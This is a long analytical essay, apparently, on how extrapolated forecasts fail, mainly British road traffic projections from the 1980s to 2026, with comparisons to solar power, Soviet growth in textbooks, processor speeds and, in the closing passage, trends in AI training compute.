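Bates and colleagues found the results encouraging for the model's main purpose, predicting traffic, and called the match in urban and rural areas impressive. They were less positive about the results for walking, bus and rail, where the errors ran in the same direction for most kinds of trip. They suspected that these errors explained some of the model's problems in London and the conurbations, where cars compete most with other ways of travelling.

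They also pointed out that the test left out the models that predict trip numbers and car ownership, and they recommended testing these in the same way. The 3.7% is therefore the error of only part of the forecasting system. Swapping one set of trip numbers for another moved the result by almost 20 percentage points, so the untested part could easily matter more than the tested one.

### A regression with an almost perfect fit

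In 2022 the department tried a second, much simpler method in response to what it called a common criticism, that its forecasts overestimated traffic. It fitted regressions to traffic from 1995 to 2020. Population alone explained 61% of the variation and national income alone explained 84%. The best regression used national income, the number of children, the number of people aged 65 and over, and an indicator for the pandemic year, 2020. Its adjusted R-squared, the share of variation explained after adjusting for the number of variables, was 0.99.

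The Department for Transport then extended the regression to 2060, which gave 486 billion vehicle miles, compared with 433 billion from the National Transport Model. The department concluded that its projections were of the right order of magnitude.

An R-squared of 0.99 means that the regression closely followed the 26 annual figures that the department used to fit it. As with the car use that Wadud and Baierl studied, traffic and national income both rose over most of the period, so a close fit is weak evidence that one drives the other. The variable for 2020 applied only to that year, so the regression could match the collapse in traffic exactly, whatever the other variables did, and the collapse counted as explained in the R-squared.

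The department also tried several combinations of variables and kept the one that fitted best. It included the numbers of children and pensioners but left out working-age adults, who do most of the driving. The number of children may well have correlated with traffic for 25 years without having much influence on it.

Even a sound relationship can go wrong outside the range of the data. Suppose income rises from 100 to 160 over the period of the data and traffic from 100 to 120. When income is 130, a straight line through these two points gives traffic of 110, and a curve through them with a constant income elasticity of 0.39 gives 110.7, a difference too small for any traffic survey to detect. If income then rises to 290, as it would in about 40 years at 1.5% a year, the straight line gives 163 and the curve 151. From the end of the data, traffic grows by 36% on the straight line and by 26%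 on the curve.

The department's two methods differed by a similar amount. The regression projected traffic growth of 35% from 2025 to 2060, and the National Transport Model projected 22%. The department attributed the gap to congestion and to the regression's use of the same growth rate for cars, vans and lorries. That explanation is plausible, but the check is weak if either figure would pass it.

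The regression also used the same income and population forecasts as the main model. It could show whether the model produced strange results from those inputs, but not whether the inputs were too optimistic, which was the fault the department had acknowledged. Fitting the regression to the years before 2008 and predicting later traffic from actual income and population would have been a harder test of the relationship.

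### Whether incentives raised the forecasts

Some critics thought the forecasts were high because the government wanted to build roads. In *Continued decreases in road travel leave Government policy exposed* (2013), Campaign for Better Transport compared a 7% fall since 1997 in the distance people drove with a forecast that car traffic in England would grow by 23% in twelve years. It accused the government of using such forecasts to justify its road programme.

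The long run of errors in one direction fits the accusation of bias, since honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way. But the forecasts from 1989 to 2013 all missed the same slowdown, so their errors were not independent. The department had the same interest in building roads in 1985, when its forecasts were far too low. The Department for Transport found that its 2018 forecast was also too low, by 3% in 2019, after adjusting for the later rebasing. The population projections, at least, came from statisticians who had no stake in building roads.

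Forecasts for individual projects are a more direct test, because their promoters need them to win funding. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2005) compared forecasts with actual use for 210 transport projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high, as one would expect if promoters exaggerated. Road forecasts were often badly wrong, but too low about as often as too high.

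This is evidence against a general habit of inflating road forecasts, but it doesn't rule out inflation by the British department. The projects came from many countries and from periods of both fast and slow growth, so forecasts that were too low in one decade could offset forecasts that were too high in the next. Induced traffic may also have hidden some of the inflation.

Officials could have produced much the same forecasts from sincere belief as from a motive to exaggerate. Until 2014, the stated official view was still that growth had only been interrupted, according to *Now we're talking*, Goodwin's May 2015 article in TransportXtra. The road programme may still have mattered, since a department that wants to build roads has little reason to look hard for faults in a forecast that supports them. Showing this would require the department's internal drafts and records of which forecasts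 it questioned.

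## 2015 to 2026: scenarios replace the single forecast and traffic grows again

In 2015 the Department for Transport replaced its central forecast with five scenarios, in which traffic grew by 19% to 55% between 2010 and 2040. In one of them, trips per person kept falling, although the department had previously treated the slowdown as temporary.

The highest case barely changed, from 55% growth by 2035 in the 2011 forecast to 55% by 2040 in the 2015 set. The lowest case fell from 34% to 19%, which made the range much more likely to include the actual outcome. Assuming steady growth, the 2015 scenarios put traffic in 2025 between 9% and 24% above its 2010 level. On current statistics, traffic in Great Britain rose by 13%. Even the lowest cases in the 1989, 2008 and 2011 forecasts were too high for 2025.

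In 2018 the Department for Transport published seven scenarios for road traffic in England and Wales up to 2050, and traffic grew in all of them. One was a reference case, two varied economic growth and fuel prices, two varied migration, one extrapolated the fall in trip rates and one assumed a shift to zero-emission vehicles.

The next set, published in December 2022, was renamed "projections". It has a core scenario and seven alternatives. The core scenario is based on official forecasts of the factors that affect traffic and on policies the government had already funded.

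| Scenario | Main assumptions | Traffic growth, 2025–2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Half of all cars drive themselves by 2047; electric cars stay cheap to run | 54% |
| High Economy | Income per person grows 0.5 points a year faster; more migration | 39% |
| Vehicle-led Decarbonisation | Nearly all vehicles are electric by 2050 and cheap to run | above the core |
| Core | Official forecasts and funded policies | 22% |
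| Regional | People and jobs move away from the south-east | about 22% |
| Behavioural Change | More home working and online shopping; fewer young drivers | 12% |
| Mode-balanced Decarbonisation | Electric cars cost as much to run as petrol ones | 11% |
| Low Economy | Income per person grows 0.5 points a year more slowly; less migration | 8% |

In its summary, the Department for Transport assigns the 8% figure to the Behavioural Change Scenario, but its detailed results show 12% for that scenario and 8% for the Low Economy Scenario.

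### What a scenario commits its author to

A scenario describes what traffic would be if its assumptions came true, so its author is responsible only for the link between those assumptions and the traffic. The department wrote that its projections were "not definitive predictions" and that the outcomes were not necessarily desirable.

This makes a scenario hard to test. Suppose by 2060 traffic has grown by 15% and income per person by 50%. In the Low Economy Scenario income per person grows by 28%, and in the High Economy Scenario by 131%. Neither scenario's assumptions came true, so the outcome can't show that either traffic projection was wrong. To test the model, someone would have to rerun it with the actual values of its inputs, and few people will want to do that for a 38-year-old model.

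A range is easier to check if it has a probability attached. If forecasters give each of their ranges an 80% chance of containing the actual result, about eight in ten should contain it. If only four do, the ranges are too narrow. The department gave no probabilities, so traffic outside its range would not contradict it, and traffic inside would be little evidence that it forecast well. Nothing discourages a very wide range either. The 2022 scenarios for 2060 run from 323 to 498 billion vehicle miles, a gap of more than half of present traffic in England and Wales.

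Scenarios let a planner test whether a road is worth building under low growth as well as high growth, which a single forecast does not encourage. The department also changed only a few assumptions in each scenario, so that readers could see how each one affected traffic. But users often need a single growth rate, and the department intended its projections as a consistent baseline for the business cases of transport schemes. TransportXtra's *DfT’s National Road Traffic Projections stir up road building debate* reported the core growth of 22% and predicted that critics would point to past overestimates. In practice the core scenario serves as a forecast, and it can be scored against actual traffic.

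### Why traffic grows in every scenario

In the core scenario, national income rises by 69% between 2025 and 2060, the cost of driving falls by 30% and the population grows by 4%. The department attributes about half of the traffic growth to income, a quarter to cheaper driving and 15% to population. The alternative scenarios change these factors, but in each one at least one of them still pushes traffic up. Even in the Low Economy Scenario, people become richer and driving gets cheaper as electric cars spread. Traffic in that scenario peaks in 2045 at 10% above its 2025 level, then falls as the population shrinks. It is the only scenario in which total traffic falls.

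Traffic grows even in the Behavioural Change Scenario, where by 2041 people make 39% fewer trips to work, 30% fewer to the shops and 55% fewer to see friends and relatives than in the core scenario. This is partly because the lost trips are mostly short and partly because shopping deliveries increase van traffic by 45%. The department holds trip rates constant after 2041, so traffic growth then returns to the core pattern.

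Each scenario starts from the core and changes only some of the assumptions, and none combines a weak economy with less travel. From 2025 to 2060, traffic grows by a factor of 1.08 in the Low Economy Scenario, 1.12 in the Behavioural Change Scenario and 1.22 in the core. If the two effects were independent, a scenario combining them would multiply traffic by roughly 1.08 × 1.12 / 1.22 = 0.99, a slight fall. So the growth in every scenario partly reflects which assumptions the department chose to combine.

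All the scenarios also come from the same model, and the department acknowledged that they leave out uncertainty in the model itself. Model error probably caused more of the miss in the 2008 forecast than wrong inputs did, so scenarios that vary only the inputs cover the smaller source of past error.

### A forecast that came out too low

The department compared the reference case of its 2018 forecast with the official statistics for each year and found that, unusually, traffic had grown faster than predicted.

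| Year | Forecast error |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.0% |
| 2016 | −1.5% |
| 2017 | −2.1% |
| 2018 | −2.2% |
| 2019 | −3.0% |
| 2020 | +26.0% |

The error is zero in 2015 because the model started from that year's traffic. For the years up to 2020, the department assumed steady growth between its published figures. It also adjusted for area, because the statistics cover Great Britain and the forecast covers only England and Wales. In 2020 the pandemic kept people at home, and within a year the forecast was far too high. That error is weak evidence about the model's quality, because nobody could have included a lockdown in the inputs in 2018.

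A third adjustment matters more. After the forecast came out, statisticians rebased the traffic figures, adding about 12.7 billion vehicle miles to the British total. The department raised the forecast to match, so that the revision would not count as an error. But the department turned out to have used statistics that it had already decided to replace.

### Re-counting the minor roads

The department can't count the traffic on every minor road, so each year it counts at a fixed sample of places. It then applies the percentage change in traffic at those places to the previous year's national estimate. Errors accumulate, so if the sample misses half a percentage point of growth each year, the estimate is about 5% too low after ten years. Once a decade, the department corrects the estimate using a much larger sample.

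Havaei-Ahary's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain 2019* presented the results of the latest reset, which revised minor-road traffic from 2010 onwards. Before the reset, the Department for Transport's *Provisional road traffic estimates GB October 2018 to September 2019* had put total traffic for those twelve months at 330.1 billion vehicle miles. After the reset, the figure for 2019 was about 356 billion. Metz (2021), in *Traffic growth on minor roads*, noted that minor-road traffic now appeared to have grown by 26% between 2010 and 2019, compared with 12% on major roads.

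The Department for Transport's *Minor road traffic estimates review* (2022) used satellite positions from more than 100,000 vehicles to classify minor roads as busy or quiet. Busy roads made up 56% of the classified sites in the 2009 sample and 61% in the 2019 sample, so part of the apparent growth in minor road traffic came from counting at busier places. In the North West, where the share of busy sites had risen by 17 percentage points, the review cut the 2019 estimate by a quarter.

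It also found plain mistakes. The department had to discard the figures for 46 sites in the 2009 sample, most commonly because the counter was beside the wrong road. One quiet street near Birmingham had a recorded flow of 23,093 vehicles a day, which almost certainly belonged to the main road alongside it. The estimates for 2012 had mistakenly used the change in traffic between 2010 and 2011.

The Department for Transport reported in September 2022 that the corrections lowered estimated 2019 traffic by 13.2% on minor roads and 5.0% overall. How much traffic grew in the 2010s depends heavily on which count one uses.

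| Statistics | 2010, billion vehicle miles | 2019, billion vehicle miles | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reset | 303 | 330 | 9% |
| After the reset of 2020 | 305 | 356 | 17% |
| After the review of 2022 | 303 | 339 | 12% |

The first row uses the twelve months to September 2019, so it slightly understates the growth.

The plateau still appears in the revised figures. Minor-road traffic was 5% higher in 2013 than in 2003 on the figures from the reset, and 0.3% lower on the current ones. Minor roads carry about a third of all traffic, so the difference amounts to about 2% of the national total. The review mainly changed estimates of the recovery. Traffic still grew faster after 2013 than the old counts had suggested, but much more slowly than the figures in use between 2020 and 2022 had suggested. The Department for Transport's *Road Traffic Estimates in Great Britain, 2022* shows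 that car traffic rose in every year from 2012 to 2019.

The department's scoring of the 2018 forecast used a figure of 12.7 billion vehicle miles, which fits the reset but not the review. The review left even the 2019 total only about 8 billion above the old count. The department therefore seems to have scored the forecast against growth that was too fast. Minor-road traffic grew by 13.7 billion vehicle miles between 2015 and 2019 on the reset figures, but by 5.0 billion on the current ones. Removing the difference of 8.7 billion leaves about 2 billion of the original shortfall of nearly 11 billion. On that basis, the 2018 forecast was less than 1% too low in 2019, so it was accurate over four years rather than biased in the opposite direction to earlier forecasts.

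### Scoring the 2022 core scenario

The core projection for 2025, the first year covered, is 356 billion vehicle miles. The projections cover England and Wales, according to the official web page for the Department for Transport's *National road traffic projections* (2022). Traffic there was about 312 billion vehicle miles in 2025, made up of 292.6 billion in England and about 19 billion in Wales. The Welsh figure is based on the 2024 total of 18.8 billion in the Department for Transport's *Regions*. If that coverage is right, the core projection was 14% too high three years after publication.

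However, the 356 billion almost certainly refers to Great Britain. The Technology Scenario grows by 54% to reach 498 billion in 2060, so it must start from about 323 billion in 2025. The core scenario can hardly start 10% higher, because the two differ in their self-driving cars, which arrive mostly in the 2040s. The department also gives 322 billion vehicle miles for cars in the core scenario in 2050, but only 307 billion in 2060 in the Vehicle-led Decarbonisation Scenario, which is supposed to have more traffic than the core. Both contradictions disappear if the department scaled the core figures up to Great Britain when it compared them with national statistics, and the 356 billion appears in that comparison. British traffic is 1.10 times that of England and Wales, and 323 × 1.10 is 355.

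The core scenario's forecast was 4% higher than actual British traffic of 342.6 billion vehicle miles. The error rises to almost 5% if motorcycles, which the model leaves out, are also removed from the actual figure. On the same basis, the Behavioural Change Scenario's starting figure of about 288 billion for England and Wales was 8% too low.

Much of the error in the core scenario probably comes from the counts. The department settled its pandemic assumptions in March 2022, six months before it published the review, and it used the higher statistics to score the 2018 forecast. On those statistics, traffic in 2019 had also been about 356 billion, so the core scenario in effect forecast that traffic in 2025 would be back at its 2019 level. On the current count, traffic in 2025 was 1.2% above its 2019 level. The forecast of change was therefore nearly right, although the forecast of the level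 was not.

Errors in different parts of the forecast also offset each other. For cars, the department had to guess how much of the fall during the pandemic would last. It considered a range from no permanent loss of traffic to a loss of 11%, and chose a 5% cut in car traffic. Car traffic in 2025 was 0.2% below its 2019 level. The lasting loss was therefore 6% if traffic would otherwise have grown by 1% a year, and almost 9% if it would have grown by the 1.5% a year that the department considered typical, so the cut was too small in both cases.

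For vans, the department projected growth from the level of early 2022, when deliveries were booming, and saw little or no evidence that traffic would fall from that level. It projected 57 billion vehicle miles in England and Wales for 2025. Actual van traffic that year was 58.8 billion vehicle miles in all of Great Britain, or between 53 and 54 billion in England and Wales if they had their usual share. The department had extrapolated a temporary surge, the opposite of its mistake before 2014, when it treated a lasting slowdown as temporary.

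### Traffic in 2025 and 2026

Total traffic in Great Britain grew by 1.9% in 2025. The Department for Transport gives these changes since 2019, the last year before the pandemic.

| Vehicle | Traffic in 2025, billion vehicle miles | Change since 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars and taxis | 262.4 | −0.2% |
| Vans | 58.8 | +10.0% |
| Lorries | 16.3 | −5.1% |
| Buses and coaches | 2.0 | −15.7% |
| Motorcycles | 3.0 | +13.1% |
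| All motor vehicles | 342.6 | +1.2% |

Van traffic grew by about 5.3 billion vehicle miles in six years, while total traffic grew by about 4.1 billion, so traffic from all other vehicles combined fell. Over 25 years, van traffic has risen by 82% and its share of the total has grown from 11% to 17%, according to the RAC Foundation.

Car traffic grew by 2.5% in 2025 and has kept recovering, more fully at weekends than on weekdays. Jervis (2026), in *UK’s weekend car use hits all-time high*, reported in November that weekend car use so far that year was 1.9% above its 2019 level, while weekday use was still lower. This is what one would expect if some commuters now work from home. The lower weekday use affects the need for wider roads more than the total suggests, because planners usually widen roads for the weekday peak.

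The National Travel Survey, by contrast, found that people in England made 841 trips each in 2025 and travelled 5,605 miles, 12% and 14% less than in 2019, according to 葉's (2026) report for a Taiwanese news service, *英國公布最新出行調查 居民年均出行次數年減近一成*. Miles per person fell by 8% from 2024, while roadside counts showed English traffic rising by 1.9%. Cars and vans account for three-quarters of the distance in the survey, so the two figures can hardly both be right. The survey switched to an online travel diary in 2025, and its organisers think this lowered the number of trips people recorded. Anyone extrapolating the new trip rate would therefore risk treating an effect of the new diary as a change in travel habits.

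The official projections do not yet account for any of this. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament in January 2026 that the department did not expect to publish new ones that year (Hansard). Road schemes still rely on growth rates based on the evidence as of March 2022. The department plans another large count of minor roads towards the end of the decade, which it considers likely to change its traffic estimates for 2020 onwards, including the 342.6 billion for 2025.

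## Extrapolated trends outside transport: which held and which bent

Road traffic became a standard example of bad forecasting because its forecasts failed, so it cannot show how often extrapolated trends fail. Outside transport, official forecasts of solar power were too low for more than fifteen years. American textbooks kept wrongly predicting that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Chip makers were roughly right about the number of transistors on a processor and badly wrong about its speed.

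### Solar power: too low year after year

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. According to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), an article on Greenpeace's news site Unearthed, the outlooks of 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015. It added 50 GW, so even the highest projection was 90% too low.

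Later outlooks started from a higher level but kept the same shape. In the 2018 main scenario, yearly additions fell steadily to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) puts additions in 2025 at more than 600 GW. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest figures, then projected roughly constant additions. British traffic forecasters made the opposite error by repeatedly expecting growth to return.

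The agency replied that its main scenario assessed where current policies would lead and was not a forecast. That would excuse a miss caused by an unexpected new policy. But a scenario that errs in the same direction for fifteen years leaves out something systematic, most likely the effect of growth on cost.

Solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. They follow an experience curve, in which every doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Suppose the world has 1,000 GW of panels and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If the total doubles every three years, the cost halves in about nine years. If the world adds a constant 100 GW a year, the first doubling takes ten years, the next takes twenty, and halving the cost takes about seventy. So a forecaster who assumes flat additions also leaves out most of the fall in cost that would have increased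 them. The actual cost of installing solar power fell by 88% between 2010 and 2025 (Kizhakedath 2026, *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*).

Recently the revisions have changed direction. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast of new renewable capacity by 2030 from 5,500 to 4,600 GW because of policy changes in the United States and China (RTÉ, *IEA trims renewables outlook*, 2025). In November 2026 it forecast 3,600 GW of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, 2026). That averages 600 GW a year over six years, the same as the 2025 level.

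This time the industry's own figures also show growth slowing. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports market growth of 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, and the trade body SolarPower Europe expects the market to shrink in 2026. A forecaster who predicts the end of growth every year will eventually be right, so an accurate forecast for 2031 would not vindicate the earlier ones.

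### The Soviet economy: an overtaking that kept receding

Paul Samuelson put Soviet output at about half of American output and growing faster in the 1961 edition of his best-selling economics textbook. *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010), an article by the economist Alex Tabarrok on Marginal Revolution, gives the dates by which Samuelson expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States.

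| Edition | Earliest overtaking | Latest overtaking | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1984 | 1997 | 23 to 36 |
| 1980 | 2002 | 2012 | 22 to 32 |

Nineteen years later, the forecast date for the Soviet economy to overtake the American one was still more than twenty years away. An economy half the size of another catches up in 23 to 36 years if it grows about 2 to 3 percentage points a year faster. At that pace, Soviet output would have risen from half of American output to between 72% and 89% by 1980. But Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that the textbooks kept the ratio constant between 1960 and 1980 while saying that the Soviet economy was growing faster. These claims contradict each other, as a reader could have noticed by comparing two editions. Another popular textbook, by McConnell, put Soviet output at half the American level in both 1963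 and 1990.

In later editions, Samuelson did not acknowledge the failure and offered little explanation beyond bad weather. Gelman compared this record with American traffic forecasts in a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, and remarked that a forecaster who has seen bad weather before should allow for more of it.

Levy and Peart attribute the mistake more to the textbooks' economic model than to political sympathy. Samuelson and McConnell assumed that every economy used its resources efficiently and chose only how to divide them, for instance between consumption and investment. Under that assumption, the Soviet Union had to grow faster because it invested more. Political sympathy is a weaker explanation because Tarshis and Heilbroner, who were further to the left, avoided the mistake in their textbooks.

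Even if the Soviet economy had been efficient, that conclusion would not follow. In the standard model of economic growth, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so higher investment raises the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. If capital earns a third of income, a common assumption, long-run output per worker is proportional to the square root of the investment rate. Doubling that rate would have raised Soviet output from 50% to about 71% of the American level, after which it would have stopped catching up.

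A defence of Samuelson on the blog Bet On It argues that his Soviet output figures were conventional wisdom and that his mistake was extrapolating the growth rates, because any society rebuilds quickly after a war. That is a fair defence of the 1961 edition of his textbook, but it is harder to apply to 1989, when the textbook still claimed that a command economy "can function and even thrive", according to Bet On It's *Why Were American Econ Textbooks So Pro-Soviet?*

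### Processors: more transistors, the same speed

In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he predicted that the doubling time would lengthen to two years. Gelsinger, an Intel executive, calculated in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that the number of transistors on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years since 1971.

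Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, was also doubling about every two years in the 1990s. In 1989 Intel forecast that a processor in 2000 would have 50 million transistors and run at more than 250 megahertz. The Pentium 4, launched in 2000, ran at 1.5 gigahertz (GHz), six times as fast. Gelsinger acknowledged that Intel had clearly underestimated the gains, and forecast a billion transistors and 20 to 30 GHz for 2010.

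Gelsinger forecast transistor counts and clock speed in the same sentence, using the same kind of extrapolation. The industry reached the forecast billion transistors, but clock speed stopped at about 4 GHz around 2005, according to *Dennard scaling* (jpluimers, 2025), so the clock speed forecast was five to seven times too high.

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. A chip's power use is roughly the number of transistors, times the clock speed, times the energy each transistor needs to switch. Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives the arithmetic for each new generation of chips. The number of transistors doubled, and for a long time the energy per switch fell by a factor of 2.8, so the clock could run 1.4 times faster on the same power (2 × 1.4 / 2.8 = 1). Later the energy per switch only halved, so doubling the transistors used up the entire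 saving and the clock speed had to stay the same.

Gelsinger anticipated this. He extended the trends to 2008, called the resulting power consumption "excessive and prohibitively large", and recommended putting several processors on one chip, which is what manufacturers did. He still ended the paper by projecting clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz. The source note to *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart for Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, labels both measurements for 1976 to 1999 and an industry forecast for 2001 to 2016 as "data".

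### How well cost trends hold on average

Three famous cases cannot give a rate of failure either. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the yearly costs of 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to milk and polystyrene. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount and forecast all of them with one simple model:

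y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change in y, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year raises the cost in every later year. The forecaster therefore starts from today's y, rather than from a line fitted through the past, and adds μ for each year ahead.

The forecast goes wrong for two reasons. Over τ years, τ new shocks arrive, which together have a variance of τK². The forecaster also has to estimate μ from the last m yearly changes. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and multiplying it by τ years gives τ²K²/m. So, apart from a correction for estimating K,

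expected squared error = K²(τ + τ²/m).

When a trend is estimated from five past changes and extrapolated five years ahead, shocks and the misjudged trend contribute equally to the expected squared error. Twenty years ahead, misjudging the trend accounts for four-fifths of it.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. For each past year in the data, they estimated μ from the previous five changes, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the results with what happened. Across the 6,391 forecasts this produced, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. They explained this by letting part of each shock carry over into the next year, and chose the size of the carry-over to match the errors. Estimates from the individual cost series were much smaller, so the width of the error bands depends partly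 on this tuning. Still, one carry-over value fitted the errors at nearly all 20 horizons.

For solar panels, the model has μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15, based on 33 yearly changes. The logarithm of the price should fall by 1.7 between 2013 and 2030, taking the price from $0.82 to about $0.15 per watt. With the carry-over, the standard deviation of the forecast is about 1.03. A 2030 price at or above the 2013 price would be 1.65 standard deviations above the forecast, which has a probability of about 5%, compared with little more than 1% without the carry-over.

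The model's formula does not account for changes in μ. If μ changes, the error grows by the amount of the change every year. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their data contain such changes but argue that the measured errors already include them.

That is true of the width of the bands. Their faster-improving technologies were also more erratic, and their fitted line gives K of about 0.28 for something that doubles every two years, as clock speed did. With ten years of data, one standard deviation of a ten-year forecast is then a factor of about five, so Intel's miss of a factor of about six would have been unremarkable. But the model would have given an equally large miss in the other direction the same probability, and only the power calculation could show which direction to expect.

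The test was also easier than real forecasting in two ways. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies after seeing their full records, so they had already dropped nuclear power, whose cost rose. And 39 of the 53 are chemicals or metals, many of whose records come from a book published in 1972. Those records end that year, just before the first oil crisis bent many other trends.

Costs may also be easier to extrapolate than quantities. Farmer and Lafond suspected that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and their own example supports this. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years, and at that rate it would supply 11% of the world's energy in 2025 and 20% by 2027. In 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of electricity, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), or roughly 3% of all energy if electricity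 accounts for 40%. The extrapolation was more than three times too high. The IEA's flat-line forecast was far too low over much the same period, so solar growth slowed, but much less than the agency expected.

### What the cases have in common

| Trend | What limits it | Effect of growth on its own cost | Successive forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| British traffic | Hours in the day, road space | Raises it, through congestion | Too low in 1985, too high from 1989 |
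| Solar power | Demand when the sun shines, grid connections | Lowers it | Too low for 15 years or more |
| Soviet output | Shrinking returns to investment | Raises it | Too high for about 20 years |
| Transistors per processor | How small and cheap they can get | Lowers it | Roughly right |
| Clock speed | Heat | Raises it, once energy savings slowed | Too low in 1989, too high in 2001 |

A fixed human limit can stop a trend, as the time people are willing to spend travelling may have done for driving. But the Soviet economy and processor clock speeds reached other kinds of limits, so the lack of a fixed human limit is only weak evidence that a trend will continue.

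How growth affects cost distinguishes the cases better. Solar panels and transistors became cheaper as manufacturers made more of them, and both trends lasted longer than sceptics expected. But this advantage can disappear. de l'Epine (2026) reports that grid operators increasingly have to switch off solar plants when they produce more than the grid can use, so although panels are getting cheaper, each new one earns less.

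Repeated errors in the same direction show that forecasters were slow to learn, but not when the trend will turn. Intel corrected an underestimate in 1989 with an overestimate in 2001, as British forecasters had done between 1985 and 1989. In both cases, the underestimate led forecasters to expect more growth shortly before growth slowed.

### Questions to ask of a trend

These records support five questions about any extrapolated trend.

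1. What produces it, and can that continue? It helps to split the trend into factors. Gelsinger attributed the fiftyfold rise in clock speed over a decade to a thirteenfold gain from better manufacturing and a fourfold gain from better design. He could then examine each separately, and found that designs were already giving diminishing returns: a new design took twice the area of the old one and ran only 1.4 times as fast.

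2. Does the total hide parts that are moving in opposite directions? SolarPower Europe expects world solar installations to fall by 8% in 2026, because it expects a 24% fall in China, according to pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW* (2026). China accounted for 382 of the 664 GW in 2025, so the forecast implies growth of about 14% in the rest of the world. A total can also be right when its parts are wrong. A review of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarises, found that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate while those of solar power were far too low.

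3. Has the measure changed? Estimates of the world's solar capacity at the end of 2025 run from 2,393 GW, in Kizhakedath's figures, to about 2,900 GW, in de l'Epine's. Part of the difference is whether statisticians count what the panels can produce or the smaller amount that reaches the grid. Transistor counts have a similar problem. Rupp, in *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, cites a 19-billion-transistor processor as evidence that the exponential trend continued, but that processor consists of four chips in one package.

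4. On which side have recent forecasts erred, and did the forecasters chase the last error? A long run of errors on one side is a reason to adjust the next forecast, but not to expect the adjustment to be safe. The useful check is whether a revision changed the explanation or only the starting point. The IEA's cut in 2025 at least named the policies responsible, which later data can test.

5. Who acts on the forecast? People can make a forecast come true. Gelsinger wrote that Intel had been enlarging its leading processors by 7% a year "to satisfy Moore's Law", so the trend held partly because the company worked to keep it. A forecast can also assume the decision it is supposed to inform. A consultant who commented on Gelman's post had worked for opponents of a water pipeline in Utah. The state's population forecast rose to the number of people the region could supply with water if it built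 the pipeline, then levelled off, and officials argued that this population made the pipeline necessary.

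## 2018 to 2026: forecasts of AI training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model. The numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten: a model with 10^26 operations took ten times as many as one with 10^25. Splitting this trend into factors is easy, because developers pay for compute:

training compute = spending per day × days of training × operations per dollar.

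*Trends in AI*, a page of estimates that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020. Training cost rose by a factor of 3.5 a year, and chip performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.49 a year from 2023. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the estimate for compute. Part of the rise in cost comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, so spending per day rose by a factor of 2.5 a year.

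| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per day | 2.5 times | 56% |
| Length of training run | 1.4 times | 20% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49 times | 24% |

About three-quarters of the growth in training compute came from developers spending more money, and a quarter from better chips. The shares are calculated using logarithms so that they add up.

### The 3.4-month doubling time

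OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. This compute had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. OpenAI made no dated forecast, but thought that as long as the trend continued, it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of 2018.

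At that rate, training compute would double 17.6 times in five years, growing about 200,000-fold. AlphaGo Zero had used roughly 2 × 10^23 operations, so the trend implied about 4 × 10^28 in 2023. The largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10^25, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which used Epoch AI's database. The extrapolation was several hundred times too high, while the worst British traffic forecast for 2025 was 57% too high.

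The error is less extreme when measured in time. On the 3.4-month trend, a model of Gemini Ultra's size would have appeared in about August 2020, a little over three years early. By the end of 2020, the trend had already reached 10^26, but the database had no model above 10^24.

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, objected within two months that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5-fold a year. If operations per dollar rise 50% a year, spending has to grow 7.7-fold a year. A training run that cost $10 million in 2018 would then have cost about $4.5 billion in 2021 and $270 billion in 2023. This is the same kind of check as Gelsinger's calculation of how much power future chips would need, and it correctly predicted the direction of the error.

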